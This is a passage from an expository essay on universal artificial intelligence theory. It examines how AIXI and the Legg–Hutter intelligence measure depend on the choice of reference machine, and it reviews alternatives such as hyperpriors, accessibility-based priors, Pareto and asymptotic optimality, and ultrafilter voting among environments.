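Allowing only simple reference machines, as Legg and Hutter suggest, would therefore not clearly exclude this one. Excluding any machine that gives almost all the weight to one environment would prevent the fall from 0.999 to 0.001, but a much smaller change in the weights can still move AIXI out of first place. Suppose that on the old machine AIXI scores 0.02 higher than an agent that goes right. If a new machine gives the heaven-and-hell environment 2 percent of the weight and shrinks the other weights in proportion, the other agent overtakes AIXI.

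Limiting interpreter length also requires an ordinary machine on which to measure that length. Leike and Hutter point out that this only replaces one choice of reference machine with another.

Leike adds an example in which old programs need no extra bits. It concerns AIXItl, a version of AIXI that Hutter designed to run on a real computer. AIXItl considers a program only if it outputs an estimate of the reward it will earn and there is a proof that this estimate is never too high. Leike's machine does everything the old machine does, but at each step it also searches a little further for a contradiction in arithmetic. If it ever found one, it would output an impossibly high estimate.

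Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the two machines always give the same output. But a proof that some program never overstates its reward would now also prove that arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore finds no program it may use. The weights of the environments haven't changed. The agent fails only because of how the machine is written, so a rule about weights or interpreter lengths wouldn't catch the problem.

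### What the proofs leave standing

The guarantees for prediction survive, as Young notes, although a bad machine can make the limits on errors as large as one likes.

AIXI also keeps part of this guarantee when it acts. While it follows its policy, its estimate of how much reward the policy will earn converges to the true value. Leike and Hutter stress that this covers only the parts of the environment the agent sees. The AIXI that does nothing will learn precisely how much reward it gets for doing nothing, but it may never learn how much it would have got for doing anything else.

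In some settings, an agent that maximizes expected reward under its prior does learn to act as well as possible. The main example is ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The process is ergodic if the agent can always get back to any state, as in a maze without one-way doors, so no mistake is permanent. The result also requires the agent to look further and further ahead as it gets older.

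Leike adds the condition that the agent's prior must contain only environments of this kind, which means the agent has to know from the start that no mistake is permanent. AIXI's prior contains every computable environment, including those with a hell, so the result doesn't apply to AIXI even in a harmless world.

### Too little exploration

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones can't spend long on experiments. At first it knows little about its environment, so it relies on its prior to decide which experiments are worth running. If an experiment looks bad under the prior, the agent doesn't run it and never gets the evidence that would have corrected the prior.

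AIXI explores exactly as much as is optimal under its own prior. But this amount varies enormously between priors, and under a dogmatic prior it can be zero.

An obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, and *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, explains the method. The agent picks a possible environment at random, with probability equal to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again. If a punishing environment had 1,024 times the weight of all the others together, the agent would still pick one of the others about once in a thousand picks. It would then probably try something new, and if it received any reward afterwards, it would know that the threat was empty. But if the threat was real, it would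 lose all its future rewards.

In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant proposed a learning phase in which the operators override the agent's controls and force it to try various actions. Another replied that nobody could tell when this phase had lasted long enough. The agent's prior might give a large weight to a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun, and no acceptable training could show the agent that it doesn't live in that world.

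The second participant also argued that the right amount of exploration depends on the prior. Suppose that two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far, and that the only experiment that could decide between them would destroy the universe if the first were true. Whether to do the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, and that probability has to come from a prior. This is a strong objection to a fixed rate of exploration, and it means that exploration can't replace a good prior when some mistakes are permanent.

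Exploration can improve the agent, but it doesn't change the measure. In the heaven-and-hell environment, the agent's first move decides everything, and the agent has to make it before observing anything. Even an agent designed to explore a great deal is in the same position as AIXI, because it has had no chance to experiment. If it goes left, it scores at most 0.001, and only a different choice of weights could change that.

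## Is any reference machine or weighting of environments the natural one?

The weights determine which agent ranks first, but the definition of a universal prior barely constrains them. Several researchers have therefore looked for a principle that would pick out one reference machine, or one set of weights, as the natural one. Ideally, the principle would exclude the heaven-and-hell machine without relying on anyone's judgment of what looks contrived.

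### The smallest machine

The simplest universal machine is an obvious candidate, but which one is simplest depends on how we measure simplicity. People usually describe a Turing machine's size by the number of states it can be in and the number of symbols it can write on its tape. Its table has one rule for each combination, so a machine with 4 states and 6 symbols has 24 rules, as does one with 6 states and 4 symbols, and neither is clearly simpler. Claude Shannon showed in *A Universal Turing Machine with Two Internal States* (1956) that a universal machine needs only two states if it has enough symbols, or only two symbols if it has enough states. Minimizing states therefore gives a very different machine from minimizing symbols. Neither count includes the number of tapes, and the machine that Ebtekar and colleagues use has four.

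Another option is to write each table out in bits and choose the shortest, but this requires choosing a code, which raises the same problem as choosing the reference machine. The length of a table depends on the code, and a code for describing machines is itself a programming language.

A rule of this kind has the advantage that it would probably exclude the heaven-and-hell machine, which is a complete ordinary machine plus a few extra rules and so is unlikely to be the smallest. But a small table doesn't guarantee sensible weights. A machine with very few rules does very little at each step, and the environments people consider simple may not have short programs on it.

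Another idea is to prefer machines that have short interpreters to and from each other. As Leike and Hutter pointed out, a limit on interpreter length still needs an ordinary machine to measure from. But whether a given prefix makes machine V behave like machine U depends only on U and V, so we might be able to identify the ordinary machines from the pattern of interpreter lengths among all machines.

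### Machines that imitate one another at random

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to use that pattern to find the natural machines. He starts with an ordinary universal machine and a bad one of the kind described earlier, which prints a million random bits when given a single 0. When a program starts with 1, the bad machine runs the rest as the ordinary one would. It therefore needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million to imitate it. Müller's idea is that contrived machines are hard to imitate, so they should seldom turn up if machines imitated one another at random.

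He makes this precise by feeding a machine random bits. After reading its first bit, a machine responds to the rest of its input exactly as some other machine would if given only those remaining bits, so we can say that it has turned into that other machine. The bad machine, for example, turns into the ordinary one when it reads a 1. Tossing a coin for each bit gives a random walk from machine to machine. (If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one.) If each machine took up a fixed share of the steps in the long run, wherever the walk began, these shares would be natural weights for the machines. Averaging a string's probability over all machines with these weights would then give a probability that didn't depend on any one of them.

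Müller proves that no such shares exist. He constructs a machine that reads its input in blocks of one bit, then two bits, then three, and so on. If a block contains only zeros, the machine turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it becomes the next machine in a sequence, which differs slightly because it reads a longer block. The chance of leaving the sequence is 1/2 at the first block, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, and it shrinks so quickly that the walk has about a 29 percent chance of never leaving. Every universal machine can turn into the first machine in the sequence, so wherever the walk starts, it may enter the sequence and never come back. In the long run, the share of steps at any particular machine falls to zero. Müller compares the construction to a computer virus, because each machine in the sequence mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

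The walk does settle down on some smaller sets of machines. In an example from Müller, a certain short word resets the machine to a home machine wherever it occurs in the input. If the word is three bits long, the home machine gets a share of at least 1/8. But somebody has to choose the word and the home machine, and different choices give different shares.

Müller rules out singling out any of these smaller sets as the natural one, because the machines' outputs can be renamed. Suppose we alter only the output of the machines in a set, swapping every 0 and 1. If a prefix made one machine imitate another before the swap, it still does afterwards. The altered set therefore has the same interpreters, the same random walk and the same shares, but those shares now belong to different strings. This works for any renaming of the outputs that a program can carry out and undo. So if one set has stable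 shares, each of its renamed copies does too, and nothing about the interpreters shows which set has the right names.

The names matter when the strings describe something. In Müller's example, a physicist has to write the state of a box of gas as a string to determine how complex it is. The physicist could list the particles' positions or their velocities first, and could use various number formats. Each choice renames the states and can change which of them count as simple.

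The same is true of environments. In the earlier example, the programs for two environments took 3 and 5 bits, and agent A beat agent B by 0.122 to 0.081. If we swap the names of the two environments, the first takes 5 bits and the second takes 3, and B wins by 0.091 to 0.066. The interpreters between the renamed machines are exactly as long as those between the originals, so we can't decide which agent should win by preferring short interpreters.

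Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the reference machine must fail. He proves this only for his own method, arguing that other methods will all face the same ambiguity of names. His argument seems sound for any method that looks only at how machines imitate one another. It doesn't rule out a method based on a property that renaming would change, such as how easy it is to build a given machine as a physical device.

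### Averaging over machines

If no single reference machine is natural, we could put a prior on the machines and average over all of them. Young studies this proposal for sequence prediction and calls the weights on the machines a hyperprior. One might expect averaging to cancel out the odd features of individual machines.

An average of the priors of universal machines is itself the prior of some universal machine. Young also proves the more surprising converse, that the prior of every universal machine, however bad, is such an average. Averaging therefore gives exactly the same collection of priors as choosing a single machine.

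Young proves, for priors over sequences, that even a bad universal prior can be written as an average over all universal machines. Because the bad prior is universal, it gives some positive weight to every computable mixture, including any average over machines we choose. Young takes a little of the weight on that average out of the bad prior. What remains, once rescaled, is still a universal prior, so it belongs to some universal machine. If we give that machine nearly all of the hyperprior's weight and spread the rest over all machines, as in the original average, we get exactly the bad prior. The proof only rearranges weights, so it should also work for environments. If it does, even the dogmatic prior that makes AIXI do nothing is an average over all universal machines.

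The theorem holds whether or not the average also includes machines that aren't universal. This is convenient, because no program can decide in general which machines are universal. Hutter had listed the search for natural machines as an open problem. Young concludes that if some class of universal machines has special advantages for prediction, that class can't allow arbitrary weights on the machines, since arbitrary weights always bring back the whole collection.

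The hyperprior does help with prediction, because it can be updated with data. Suppose that one source produces a set of independent sequences, and that the hyperprior gives this source a weight of 1/1,024. Compared with a predictor given the source, the hierarchical method loses at most 10 bits over the whole set, however large it is. For 1,000 sequences, that is at most a hundredth of a bit each on average. Young says that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine, but enough data make the dependence negligible. Data can't reduce the dependence in a ranking of agents, because the weights must be set before anyone can calculate a score.

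### Statements that hold on every machine

We could also stop looking for the right machine and accept only statements that hold on all of them. Müller uses this rule in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), which he wrote with a philosopher who disagrees with him. They debate a theory on which reality consists of first-person states, and the chance of each next state is a probability like Solomonoff's. The theory needs a universal machine, but they write that its claims are only those that stay the same whichever machine one uses, provided that one doesn't switch machines as more bits come in.

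This is still enough for many predictions. After a long enough run of 1s, for example, the next bit is almost certain to be another 1 under every universal machine. McQueen and Müller also explain why the differences between machines are small in one important respect. The ratio between the probabilities that two universal machines give to a string stays within fixed limits, however long the string is. By contrast, a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time makes a run of 1,000 heads about 400 million times as probable as a fair coin does, and that ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer.

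But the limits can be very wide, so the rule is of little use for short strings. McQueen and Müller accept that nobody can say exactly how long a string must be before the theory's predictions apply. They compare this to approximations in physics that work when some quantity is small, even though "small" has no exact definition.

No ranking of agents holds under this rule, unless the agents choose at random or never behave differently. The heaven-and-hell argument applies wherever two agents with the same history act differently, because a program can produce that history and then reward only one agent's choice. Agent C beat A and B under any weights only because the example had just two environments.

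A weaker version of the rule, which covers only machines near a stated one, preserves some rankings. In the two-environment example, A's advantage in the first environment adds 0.050 to its lead and its disadvantage in the second subtracts 0.009. If a new machine at most doubles or halves each weight, the advantage still adds at least 0.025 and the disadvantage subtracts at most 0.019, so A stays ahead. If each weight can change by a factor of four, A can lose. To guarantee a lead when interpreters can be as long as 20 bits, the gains would have to be about a trillion times the losses, a ratio that few comparisons between capable agents are likely to reach.

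### Giving every environment the same weight

Equal weights, which may seem the fairest choice, are impossible when there are infinitely many environments. Müller's method has the same problem. If a set of machines contains enough renamed copies of its members, symmetry forces infinitely many strings to have the same probability, which can only be zero.

Equal weights are possible in a finite world, and Ebtekar and colleagues show their effect with a small example. An unknown function assigns a whole number from 0 to 18 to each whole number from 0 to 18. A learner sees that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where it takes 0. There are 19^16 functions that fit these observations, and they are split equally among the nineteen possible answers. If all functions have the same weight, the answer most people would give, 0, has a 1/19 chance of being right, the same as any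 other. The learner has therefore learned nothing about the other sixteen points. This is a no-free-lunch theorem. On average, a learner that looks for patterns does no better on unseen points than one that always answers 7.

Experience with other problems doesn't help either. Predicting what the next problem will be like from past ones is itself a learning problem, so the same count applies to it. If every possible series of problems has equal weight, the solutions to the first hundred are no evidence about the next, even if simple rules solved most of them.

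Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about evolution. They imagine a huge population of creatures, each of which computes some function from birth. Every day the environment gives them all one number, and only those that return that number survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those three right. But if every function was equally common in the original population, only one survivor in nineteen will pass a test on a new number. Selection can produce creatures that do well on new tests only if some functions were more common than others to begin with.

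Giving everything equal weight does not remove the choice either, because somebody has to decide what to count as the things being weighted. Ebtekar and colleagues describe two families of rules, each with 361 members. The first contains every rule of the form ax + b, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 18 and the output is the remainder after dividing by 19. The second contains every rule of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, with the same range for a and b and the same division by 19. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to each rule in the first family and sees that 4 goes to 4 and 8 goes to 8. Only one rule fits, and it takes 0 to 0. If another learner gives equal weight to each rule in the second family and sees the same two observations, only one rule fits again, but it takes 0 to 9, so the two learners are certain of different answers.

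If all environments get equal weight, every agent can end up with the same score. Suppose an agent makes one move, left or right, and each move earns either 0 or 1. There are four possible environments: neither move earns 1, only left does, only right does, or both do. Each move earns 1 in two of the four. Over more moves, if the environments include every way of assigning rewards to histories, the next reward is 1 in half of the environments consistent with the history so far, whatever the agent has done. Every agent therefore averages one half, as if the measure used the indifference prior.

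Bill Hibbard studied this problem in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009). He showed that the Legg–Hutter measure can be unbiased only if one restricts the choice of universal machine. He then adapted the measure to finite state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version. A measure that ranks one agent above another has to favour some environments, so the question is which preference one can defend. (Michael Timothy Bennett's theory also uses a uniform distribution over tasks, but starts from a physical system.)

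### Taking the weights from the world

One defence is to give environments the weights they have in reality. People want AI systems to work in this world and care little about how they would do in a typical computable universe.

Ben Goertzel proposed a measure of this kind in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He defined pragmatic general intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to one distribution over environments and another over goals. A second version also accounts for the computing resources the agent uses, which Legg and Hutter had decided to ignore. Goertzel wanted to describe humans and practical AI systems, which are general to some degree but specialize in particular environments and goals. His formula accepts any distributions, so its users have to supply them.

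In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) objected that under many reference machines an agent would have almost no chance of meeting another agent, although social life is one of the main things people need intelligence for. They proposed a Darwin–Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection, which favours environments containing other agents that have themselves evolved. They conceded that it leaves many options open and can't be computed. For practical use, they suggested building tests in stages, with agents that had passed one level serving as the other players in the next.

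These proposals give much more weight to the domains that people care about, but the world doesn't come with a list of environments and a weight for each. Suppose the first environment in the example of A and B is answering email and the second is surgery. A ranks first if email has a weight of more than 3/7. Weighting by how often each task occurs gives email almost all the weight, so A wins, but weighting by what is at stake could easily give surgery more than 4/7, and then B would win. Both weightings describe the actual world accurately. An evolutionary distribution raises similar questions, such as which organisms to start with and how long to let them evolve. The starting population matters a great deal in Ebtekar and colleagues' example.

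Weights based on how often environments occur in the world also describe the past. If conditions change, partly because of the AI systems themselves, the frequencies of a few years ago may be a poor guide. The no-free-lunch theorem applies here too, so any reason to expect those frequencies to continue would have to come from favoring some possible futures over others.

### Measuring simplicity from a stated position

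Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing the idea of absolute simplicity with that of how accessible a piece of information is to a particular observer. They measure accessibility by the length of the shortest instruction that would let the observer get the information. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with no other resources needs the whole text, someone with decompression software needs only a compressed file, and someone with an internet connection needs only a one-line command. For someone who knows the play by heart, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough.

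They call everything an observer can draw on the observer's "information vantage point". Formally, it consists of a universal machine U and an extra tape, q, on which programs can look up data. For an AI program on an ordinary computer, q might hold the contents of the disk and a snapshot of the web, including language models it could download. A short program can then call up a huge one by giving its address. Programming languages are also on the tape, so an observer who prefers Python to LISP needs only enough bits to point to Python.

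More data on the tape isn't always better. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's fictional library, which contains every possible 410-page book. It would be useless as a source of information, because directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book. If a librarian put *Hamlet* on an altar, that book would become easy to find. So the arrangement of the tape matters as well as its contents, because it affects how hard each item is to find.

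The main theorem compares Solomonoff's method, given q, with any rival predictor. The measure of error is log loss, which depends on the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4 and zero for certainty. The regret is the total loss of Solomonoff's method minus the rival's total loss. Under the theorem, the regret is at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and q doesn't supply, plus a constant that depends only on U.

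Suppose describing some data from our vantage point takes about 1,000 bits, or 990 if we also have the rival's code. The rival can then beat us by at most about 10 bits in total, however long the data is. But if someone has written the answers into the rival's code, having that code might shorten the description to almost nothing, and the rival could beat us by about 1,000 bits.

A second theorem limits how anyone could produce such a rival. A program with 50 bits of new code, working only from q and random numbers, will on average produce a predictor with at most about 50 bits of extra information about the data. To do much better, its designer would need information from outside the vantage point or a great deal of luck.

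Unlike most defences of simplicity, this argument requires no assumptions about the world. It guarantees, for every sequence, that no predictor we could realistically have built would have done much better than this method, though the method's predictions may still be inaccurate. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a more familiar guarantee, that the method does nearly as well as possible if a sufficiently simple random process generates the data. They consider this one weaker, because we know what information we have but can't be sure that the world is simple from our standpoint.

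### The agreed machine

The constant in the theorem still depends on U, so Ebtekar and colleagues want everyone to agree on U. They suggest a minimal machine that is easy to realize physically and keeps the constants small. People could still use other machines by putting interpreters for them on their own tapes. If three machines were common knowledge, all three interpreters could go at the start of the tape, and a program would need only a short pointer to the right one. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the exact choice of U then matters little.

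That conclusion is reasonable for prediction but not for ranking agents, because keeping the constants small wouldn't rule out the heaven-and-hell machine.

The theorem doesn't cover agents. It depends on log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor divide its probability among several outcomes. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that many real tasks require a commitment to one action, and that the bound fails even when a predictor only has to name the next bit and is scored as right or wrong. They expect models of agents based on their predictor, such as AIXI, to help researchers foresee what future systems will do, but they don't claim that such an agent would rank first in any absolute sense.

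We could still use a vantage point to define a relative ranking. The weights in the Legg–Hutter measure would then depend on how many bits it takes to describe an environment given q, which would change them enormously. The rules of chess take many bits to write from scratch, but only a short address if q contains a chess program. The same goes for a hospital simulator that somebody has put online. These environments might then affect the score noticeably, which they hardly do in the original measure. Environments that nobody had written about would count for less by comparison, and two testers with different tapes could rank the same agents differently. Each could publish their tape, and anyone with enough computing power to approximate the scores could check the result. The ranking would be objective relative to the tape, as a passenger's speed is relative to the train.

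Listing the data isn't quite enough to fix the standard. Suppose a predictor has a record of a long run of 0s and must predict the first bit of a new sequence. If it treats the new sequence as a continuation of the run, it becomes almost certain of another 0 as the run gets longer. If it starts afresh and keeps the run on its tape as background information, the probability it gives to a 1 never falls below a fixed level. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that the two methods compete against different rivals, with the first aiming to do well over the whole history and the second on the new sequence alone. A tester would also have to state which method the standard uses.

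### The philosophers' doubts

Some philosophers doubt that Solomonoff's method deserves its status as an ideal, whichever reference machine it uses. Sterkenburg argued in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that the theory can't justify a preference for simplicity. He thinks the proofs rely on an assumption about what is computable, and that describing this as a discovery about simplicity is misleading. Ebtekar and colleagues accept part of this criticism. Other researchers explain the success of machine learning by the low complexity of real data, and Ebtekar and colleagues, citing Sterkenburg's later work, ask what that complexity is relative to, and why. They answer by replacing simplicity with accessibility.

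The answer is less convincing about time, because a predictor can count as accessible even when it is far out of reach for any real engineer. Ebtekar and colleagues call a predictor accessible if a short program can find it, even if the program would need longer than the age of the universe. They acknowledge that, on this definition, Plato might have been able to discover the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with unlimited computing power.

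Young reports another objection from Sterkenburg's doctoral thesis, *Universal Prediction* (2018), that no computable approximation can have any of the method's optimality properties. The basic difficulty, which Ebtekar and colleagues describe themselves, is that every computable predictor has a rival that takes about the same time to run, confidently predicts the opposite and, on some sequence, beats it by an unlimited amount. Adding that rival to the mixture doesn't solve the problem, because the new mixture will also have a rival.

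## Can the best agent be defined without weighting environments?

The Legg–Hutter measure needs weights because it adds up an agent's values in different environments. A criterion that judged agents without adding up these values could do without weights, so nobody would have to choose a reference machine.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This test doesn't require weighting the environments. In the two-environment example, neither A (0.9 and 0.3) nor B (0.5 and 0.6) is Pareto optimal, because C (0.95 and 0.7) does better than both in each environment. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal across all computable environments. But Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy is too, so Pareto optimality is no reason to prefer AIXI.

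Leike and Hutter's proof starts with any policy and any challenger that supposedly does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. At some point the two must act differently after the same history. Suppose this first happens in round 10, when the policy goes left and the challenger goes right. We can then build a delayed version of the heaven-and-hell environment. For nine rounds it repeats the observations and rewards of the shared history, whatever the agent does. In round 10, going left leads to heaven and anything else leads to hell. Both get the same rewards for nine rounds, and after that the policy gets full reward and the challenger gets none. So the challenger does not do at least as well in every environment. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", and every policy has one against every possible challenger.

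Like the original heaven-and-hell environment, a buddy environment is computable even if the policy isn't. It also needs very little memory, since twelve states are enough here: one for each of the ten rounds, one for heaven and one for hell. Leike and Hutter point out that the theorem therefore holds even for environments with finitely many states, provided the agent can't always see which state it is in. If agents make only one move, left or right, two environments are enough, one that rewards left and one that rewards right.

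Removing complicated environments from the comparison therefore doesn't help. Pareto optimality could exclude some policies only if we removed enough of the buddy environments, and we would need a reason to think that certain choices are never rewarded.

### Doing well in the long run

Another criterion is whether an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its position. Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions in 2011, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) set out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Both use the gap between the reward the agent can expect from now on and the most that any policy could expect after the same history. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over all rounds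 so far shrinks to zero.

Suppose one slot machine pays 1 with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. An agent plays the worse machine in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one in all other rounds. It chooses badly in only 11 of the first 1,024 rounds, and the proportion keeps falling toward zero, which is enough for the weak version. The agent fails the strong version because the gap reopens by the same amount each time it returns to the worse machine.

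Neither version mentions a prior. Every universal machine can run the same environments, so changing the reference machine can't change which agents pass.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails even the weak version. Cohen and colleagues show why with a simplified agent of the same type. The agent can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one that gives 0 but may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown round. It assigns a probability of 1/2 to the switch never happening and spreads the other half over the rounds when it could happen, favouring early ones. It also values each round's reward 10 percent less than the previous round's.

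At the start, the risky action is worth trying once. There is a 1/4 chance that it already gives a reward, and trying it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt would then have an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent sticks to the safe action. If the risky action starts giving rewards in round 150, the agent will keep getting 0.5 forever when it could get 1. This happens even though the agent's prior is quite moderate, unlike the dogmatic prior that can keep AIXI doing nothing.

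### Agents that keep exploring

An agent can pass the weak version by exploring more than is optimal under its prior. Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp agent calculates how far a burst of exploration could be expected to shift its probabilities for the different environments, and explores whenever this amount is above a threshold that falls over time. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the bursts become rarer.

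Leike and three colleagues proved in 2016 that Thompson sampling also passes. With this method, the agent picks an environment at random, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again. The real environment's probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps picking it and learns how well the best policy for it performs. If the agent picks an environment that wrongly implies it could do better, acting on it reveals the error and makes that environment improbable.

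In 2015 Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing a 2011 theorem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) nevertheless describes an agent that achieves it, called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. The theorem doesn't rule out Inq because it covers only deterministic policies, which never choose at random, and Inq does choose at random.

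Randomness helps because a deterministic agent either explores in a given round or doesn't. If it explores infinitely often, the gap can reopen infinitely often, as it does with the slot machines. An agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t also never stops exploring, and on average it explores about 14 times in the first million rounds and 21 times in the first billion. But its chance of exploring in a given round shrinks towards zero, so its expected loss does too.

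But exploring at random moments isn't enough in some environments. If an opportunity comes up only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, an agent that explores in round t with probability 1/t will explore in only two of those rounds on average, even if it runs forever. Inq's chance of exploring depends instead on how much it expects to learn. It considers "expeditions" of every length, and the more information it expects from one, the more likely it is to take a step of it. As less remains to learn, its total chance of exploring falls to zero.

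The proof works for any prior that gives the real environment some probability, as long as the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. A bad prior can therefore delay Inq's approach to optimal performance but can't prevent it. The proof also requires that Inq not become more and more farsighted as it ages. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspected in 2019 that no agent without this limit could be strongly asymptotically optimal. Inq is uncomputable, and they note that no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

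### Late success and early death

Asymptotic optimality is thus independent of the reference machine, and some agents achieve it, but it is a poor definition of the best agent because performance over any finite period doesn't affect whether an agent meets it. An agent could act at random for a billion rounds, then start running Inq from scratch, and still be strongly asymptotically optimal.

The criterion also ignores opportunities the agent has thrown away. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that destroys itself in the first round and earns nothing afterwards. From the second round on, no policy could do better, so the agent counts as optimal. Both first moves are likewise acceptable in the heaven-and-hell environment, because an agent in hell is doing as well as any agent can there. The criterion avoids the argument that defeated the Legg–Hutter ranking only because it treats heaven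 and hell as equally good results. Leike and Hutter add that an agent could meet the weak version of the criterion by heading for traps, since the best policy inside a trap may be very easy to find.

The criterion also doesn't rank the agents that meet it. Cohen and colleagues tested simplified versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on simulated grids, where the agent had to find a square that gave a reward 75 percent of the time. All three did about equally well on a 10-by-10 grid, but on a 20-by-20 grid Inq matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. The full versions of all three are at least weakly asymptotically optimal, so the weak criterion can't be used to rank them by differences of this kind.

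The most serious objection is that agents have to take terrible risks to meet the criterion. Suppose an agent has pressed an unmarked button ten times, with poor results, and never presses it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh press, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart, so if it were in that environment, it would never get the reward. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore press the button again, and the same reasoning applies after the eleventh press and every later one.

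If each press has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call this loss incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The proofs assume that the real environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum forever, but BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even without this assumption.

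AIXI stops exploring, so it fails the standard of asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable, given what continued exploration leads to. If they are right, failing this standard may count in an agent's favour. One of the three researchers describes something he did as a child that would also fail it. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it, although he realized that he might be missing something wonderful.

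They propose a more modest guarantee. Their agent Mentee explores only by letting a mentor, possibly a human, choose the action. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask it. This is safer if the mentor is careful, but the standard is relative to the mentor, so a bad mentor makes the guarantee weak.

### Letting environments vote

Alexander compares two agents by imagining an election in which the environments are the voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. He considers only agents and environments that involve no randomness. The margin doesn't matter, so a lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that for every environment, there is another that differs only in that its rewards are 10,000 times as large.

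Some rule has to combine the environments' votes, and majority rule can produce a cycle. Suppose one environment ranks three agents A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem extends the problem beyond majority rule. It applies when there are finitely many voters and at least three options, and the rule must respect unanimous preferences and rank any two options only by how voters rank those two. The only such rule that always gives a consistent ranking is dictatorship, which here would mean letting one environment decide everything. Alexander shows that this would be a bad test, because for any agent there is another that ignores everything it observes, plays back the first agent's moves and earns the same reward in that environment.

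Kirman and Sondermann proved in 1972 that other rules are possible with infinitely many voters. Their rules depend on an *ultrafilter*, which we can think of as a list of winning coalitions. The empty coalition never wins. Adding voters to a winning coalition leaves it winning, and the voters shared by two winning coalitions also form a winning coalition. If we divide all the voters into two camps, one of them wins. An ultrafilter is *free* if no single voter wins alone. Alexander ranks A above B if the environments in which A earns more reward form a winning coalition. For any two agents this gives exactly one result (A, B or a tie), and the rankings never form a cycle.

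He can then prove theorems relating the intelligence of different agents. Suppose a team of two agents waits for the first observation, then acts as its first member if the observation is an even number and as its second member if it is odd. If each member of one team is more intelligent than the corresponding member of another, the first team is more intelligent too. This can fail when intelligence is a weighted average of scores across environments. Say environments with an even first observation have the same total weight as those with an odd one. One agent scores 0.4 in even environments and 0.9 in odd ones, and its partner scores 0.9 and 0.4. Each averages 0.65, but their team scores 0.4 because it always acts as the member that scores lower. A team of two agents that score 0.5 everywhere would beat it.

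The theorem holds for Alexander's comparison because either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning coalition. If the even ones do, the team ranks equal to its first member, whatever the second member can do. Another theorem shows that an agent can't become more intelligent by quitting once it has earned a certain total reward, provided that environments never punish and an agent that skips its turn gets nothing. Alexander thinks that if environments do punish, the ranking should depend on how much risk we are willing to take.

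But someone has to choose the ultrafilter, and the choice can reverse the result. For any infinite set of environments, some free ultrafilter counts that set as a majority. If two agents ever act differently after the same history, each has infinitely many buddy environments, in which it earns more reward than the other. There are infinitely many because they can differ in what the agent observes later. Some free ultrafilters therefore rank A above B, and others rank B above A. Alexander accepts that rankings can differ and suggests that they measure different kinds of intelligence. He calls the ultrafilter a "catch-all parameter" that covers decisions about risk and about how to weigh early rewards against late ones.

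A free ultrafilter is also at the opposite extreme from the Legg–Hutter measure, in which a finite list of environments determines almost the whole score. Its rules imply that no finite coalition of environments can win. An agent could therefore lose in every environment with a complexity of 100 bits or less, and in every situation a human has ever faced, and still rank first.

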